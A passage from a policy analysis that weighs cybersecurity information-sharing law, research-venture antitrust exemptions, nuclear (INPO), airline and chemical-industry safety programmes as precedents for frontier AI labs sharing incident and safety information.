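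These figures cover only one channel, and they have no baseline from before the Act. Companies also share directly and through industry groups, some of which are older than the Act. Banks set up a centre for sharing threat information in 1999. In 2014 competing security companies founded the Cyber Threat Alliance, which requires each member to contribute. That same year, the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not obstruct properly designed sharing of this kind. The exemption may therefore have removed a legal risk that was already small.

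CNAS (2026), a security think tank that supports the Act, argues that it gave companies the legal confidence to share information. But some companies apparently never gained that confidence. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, lists barriers that remained a decade after the Act. According to the Justice Department's review, some companies still believed that sharing could raise legal and competitive issues, including antitrust problems. Others feared that cooperating with law enforcement would hurt their business or bring trouble with regulators.

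Such beliefs are consistent with either explanation. Company lawyers may be so cautious that even a clear statute does not reassure them, or managers may cite antitrust law when they are really worried about competition. Either way, AI labs might not start sharing freely as soon as an exemption passed.

### What happened when the protections lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and then failed to renew it in time. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). They are due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

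Sharing apparently did not collapse when the legal protection lapsed, which suggests that the protection was not essential. A former Defense Department adviser, cited by the law firm Baker McKenzie, had predicted that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". About a month into the first lapse, a senior official at the agency that runs the automated scheme said that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). A year later Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, had not seen "too much change" either, Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His evidence is especially relevant to AI because the Alliance's members, like AI labs, compete with one another.

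Other accounts were more pessimistic. In Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, in-house professionals called the loss of protection that autumn's government shutdown's most tangible effect on the private sector. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Nobody appears to have published counts of what companies shared during the lapses.

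The lapses were also too short to be a strong test. Companies expected Congress to restore the protections, and one Senate bill would have covered the gap retroactively. Halcyon, a security firm, told MeriTalk that it would keep sharing as though the Act were still in force. Automated feeds keep running unless someone turns them off.

This evidence suggests that legal protection matters more for starting a relationship than for maintaining one. Labs outside the Frontier Model Forum have no such relationship, so legal uncertainty could deter them more than it deterred established cybersecurity partners. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that experts were concerned that uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. Congressional Research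 Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically mention AI. Daniel believes the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would add distillation attacks to them.

### Research ventures after 1984

An older example is the research-venture statute, which protects partners from triple damages if they notify the government of their venture. By the end of 2000, companies had registered more than 800 ventures under the statute, according to National Science Foundation figures. New registrations peaked at more than 100 in 1995 and then fell sharply, although Congress had not weakened the protection.

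It is unclear how many of these ventures the law made possible. Some companies registered work they had already begun. For example, US computer and chip makers founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in 1982, two years before the law. Other ventures never registered. Government money may also have caused the rise and fall, because a federal programme that funded joint industrial research grew quickly in the early 1990s and lost much of its budget after 1995.

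Some research ventures may also have served as a cover for collusion, according to *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2010) by Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland. In 1993, the Justice Department made it more attractive for cartel members to confess, which made collusion riskier but did not change the scientific value of joint research. The probability of joining a venture then fell by about a third among telecommunications companies and among computer and chip makers, and by 27 percent among oil refiners. Critics who suspect the AI labs of wanting a cartel could cite this finding as a reason to keep any exemption narrow.

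Rivalry also limited what companies did together after the law allowed it. In 1987, 14 US chipmakers formed Sematech to catch up with Japanese competitors, and the US government paid about half the cost. The members first planned to develop manufacturing processes jointly, but several were unwilling to share their best methods, so Sematech turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman described this change in a 1994 study.

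Sematech had legal protection, public money and a common foreign competitor, yet its members were still reluctant to share processes. This is good evidence that rivalry discourages cooperation. Similarly, the AI labs do joint work but are not known to exchange unpublished alignment methods.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and misled the operators. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977. Staff there recognised the problem in time, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

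By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear at private meetings how their plants compare.

INPO can also pressure a company that ignores it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had been criticising the plant for years, then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear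 power everywhere.

Nuclear plant operators share both the blame and the costs when one of them has an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. If the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) fails to persuade an operator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close the plant. Confidentiality also helps, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from the public because the industry had supplied them voluntarily.

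Antitrust law was hardly an obstacle, because INPO did not limit how much electricity its members sold. Most operators were also regulated monopolies in separate territories, so a utility that admitted a fault did not lose customers to another. This fits the rivalry explanation, since the companies competed little and cooperated closely.

Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, and INPO survived. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found no evidence that safety worsened at plants whose owners began selling power in these markets, and it improved on some measures. These plants lose revenue during an unplanned shutdown, so commercial pressure can favour safety. AI labs have a weaker incentive because a model with a dangerous flaw can keep earning money.

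### Airlines and shared safety data

Airlines are a closer match to AI labs, because they compete hard for passengers. OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited them as a precedent for safety work between labs. Their cooperation also came after one company's warning failed to reach another. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake. United had told its own pilots, but TWA had not received the warning.

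In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots had been unwilling to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA receives the reports and removes names. The FAA generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data and staff reports through a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit. Its analysts look for dangers across the industry without revealing which airline had which problem.

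FAA rules limit the public release of this information and its use for punishment, but they don't always keep it out of court. In 2008 a federal court refused to treat pilots' safety reports as privileged in litigation over a crash in Lexington, Kentucky. Airlines continued to collect and share such reports despite the risk of disclosure in court. Mistrust inside companies did more damage at the time. Reporting programmes at American Airlines and some other carriers lapsed because managers and pilots' unions disagreed about discipline.

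The airline industry's experience partly supports the legal explanation, because people reported problems more freely once they were protected from punishment by regulators. But that protection had little to do with antitrust. Airlines also show that companies can compete on price and routes while cooperating on safety. They fly the same types of aircraft, so one airline's report about a faulty sensor helps its competitors without revealing its fares or plans. They also rarely advertise themselves as safer than one another, because talking about crashes may put people off flying altogether.

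Labs do compete on safety. Anthropic uses its safety practices to attract staff, and business customers want models that follow instructions reliably. Each lab also builds its own models, so a detailed account of a failure may reveal how the lab trained them. The closest equivalent to a shared aircraft part is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and Forum members already exchange this kind of information.

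### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Four years later the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to accept. At first, members assessed their own compliance, and the association is not known to have expelled any of them during the 1990s for breaking the codes.

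Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code. It uses government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare plants owned by members with plants owned by other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox argue that without penalties, a code attracts companies that want the reputation it brings without improving their practices.

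Later research found mixed results. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. The first study found that members' toxic air pollution was about 16 percent higher than it would have been without the programme. The second found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion makes the news and harms the whole industry, while a slow rise in emissions attracts less attention.

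Antitrust law did not stop these companies from adopting a common code, so their poor record on pollution is evidence that removing legal barriers is not enough. The record fits the mistrust explanation better, because no member could be sure that others were keeping their promises. But antitrust law may have discouraged penalties. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that cutting off a competitor without a fair hearing could violate antitrust law, so a trade association's lawyers would have known that expelling a member might lead to a lawsuit.

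The White House accord of September 2026 requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years, but the accord has no known penalty for violations.

### How frontier labs compare

The table compares the conditions that helped or hindered cooperation in the three industries with those facing frontier labs. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Airlines | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier labs |
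|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A regulator can stop unsafe operations | Yes | Yes | In some cases | Rarely |
| Safety reports have legal protection | Mostly | Mostly | Little | Little |
| Companies compete over safety | Little | Little | Little | Considerably |

AI companies increasingly share blame, but unevenly. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 named five companies, and the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a rival can present such a failure as a reason to choose its own models.

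None of the three industries is a precedent for a coordinated pause. INPO, the airlines' data programme and Responsible Care did not ask members to sell less or delay better products. The NRC did stop issuing new operating licences for about a year after Three Mile Island, but that was a government decision that bound every operator. These cases are more useful for judging whether labs could share information about incidents than whether they could slow down together.

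Sharing accident costs, as the nuclear industry does, could make it worthwhile even for rivals to warn each other. Suppose five labs had to split the cost of any accident equally, so that each paid 20 units if a rival had a 100-unit accident. In the earlier example, a warning from Lab A led Lab B to fix a flaw, which cut Lab B's chance of an accident from 10 to 2 percent. That would now save Lab A an expected 1.6 units. If Lab A already kept careful records, the warning email would add only 1 unit to its expected losses in court, so it would gain by sending the email. The email would add 7 units if Lab A had written little down, and the lab would still stay silent unless the law protected the report.
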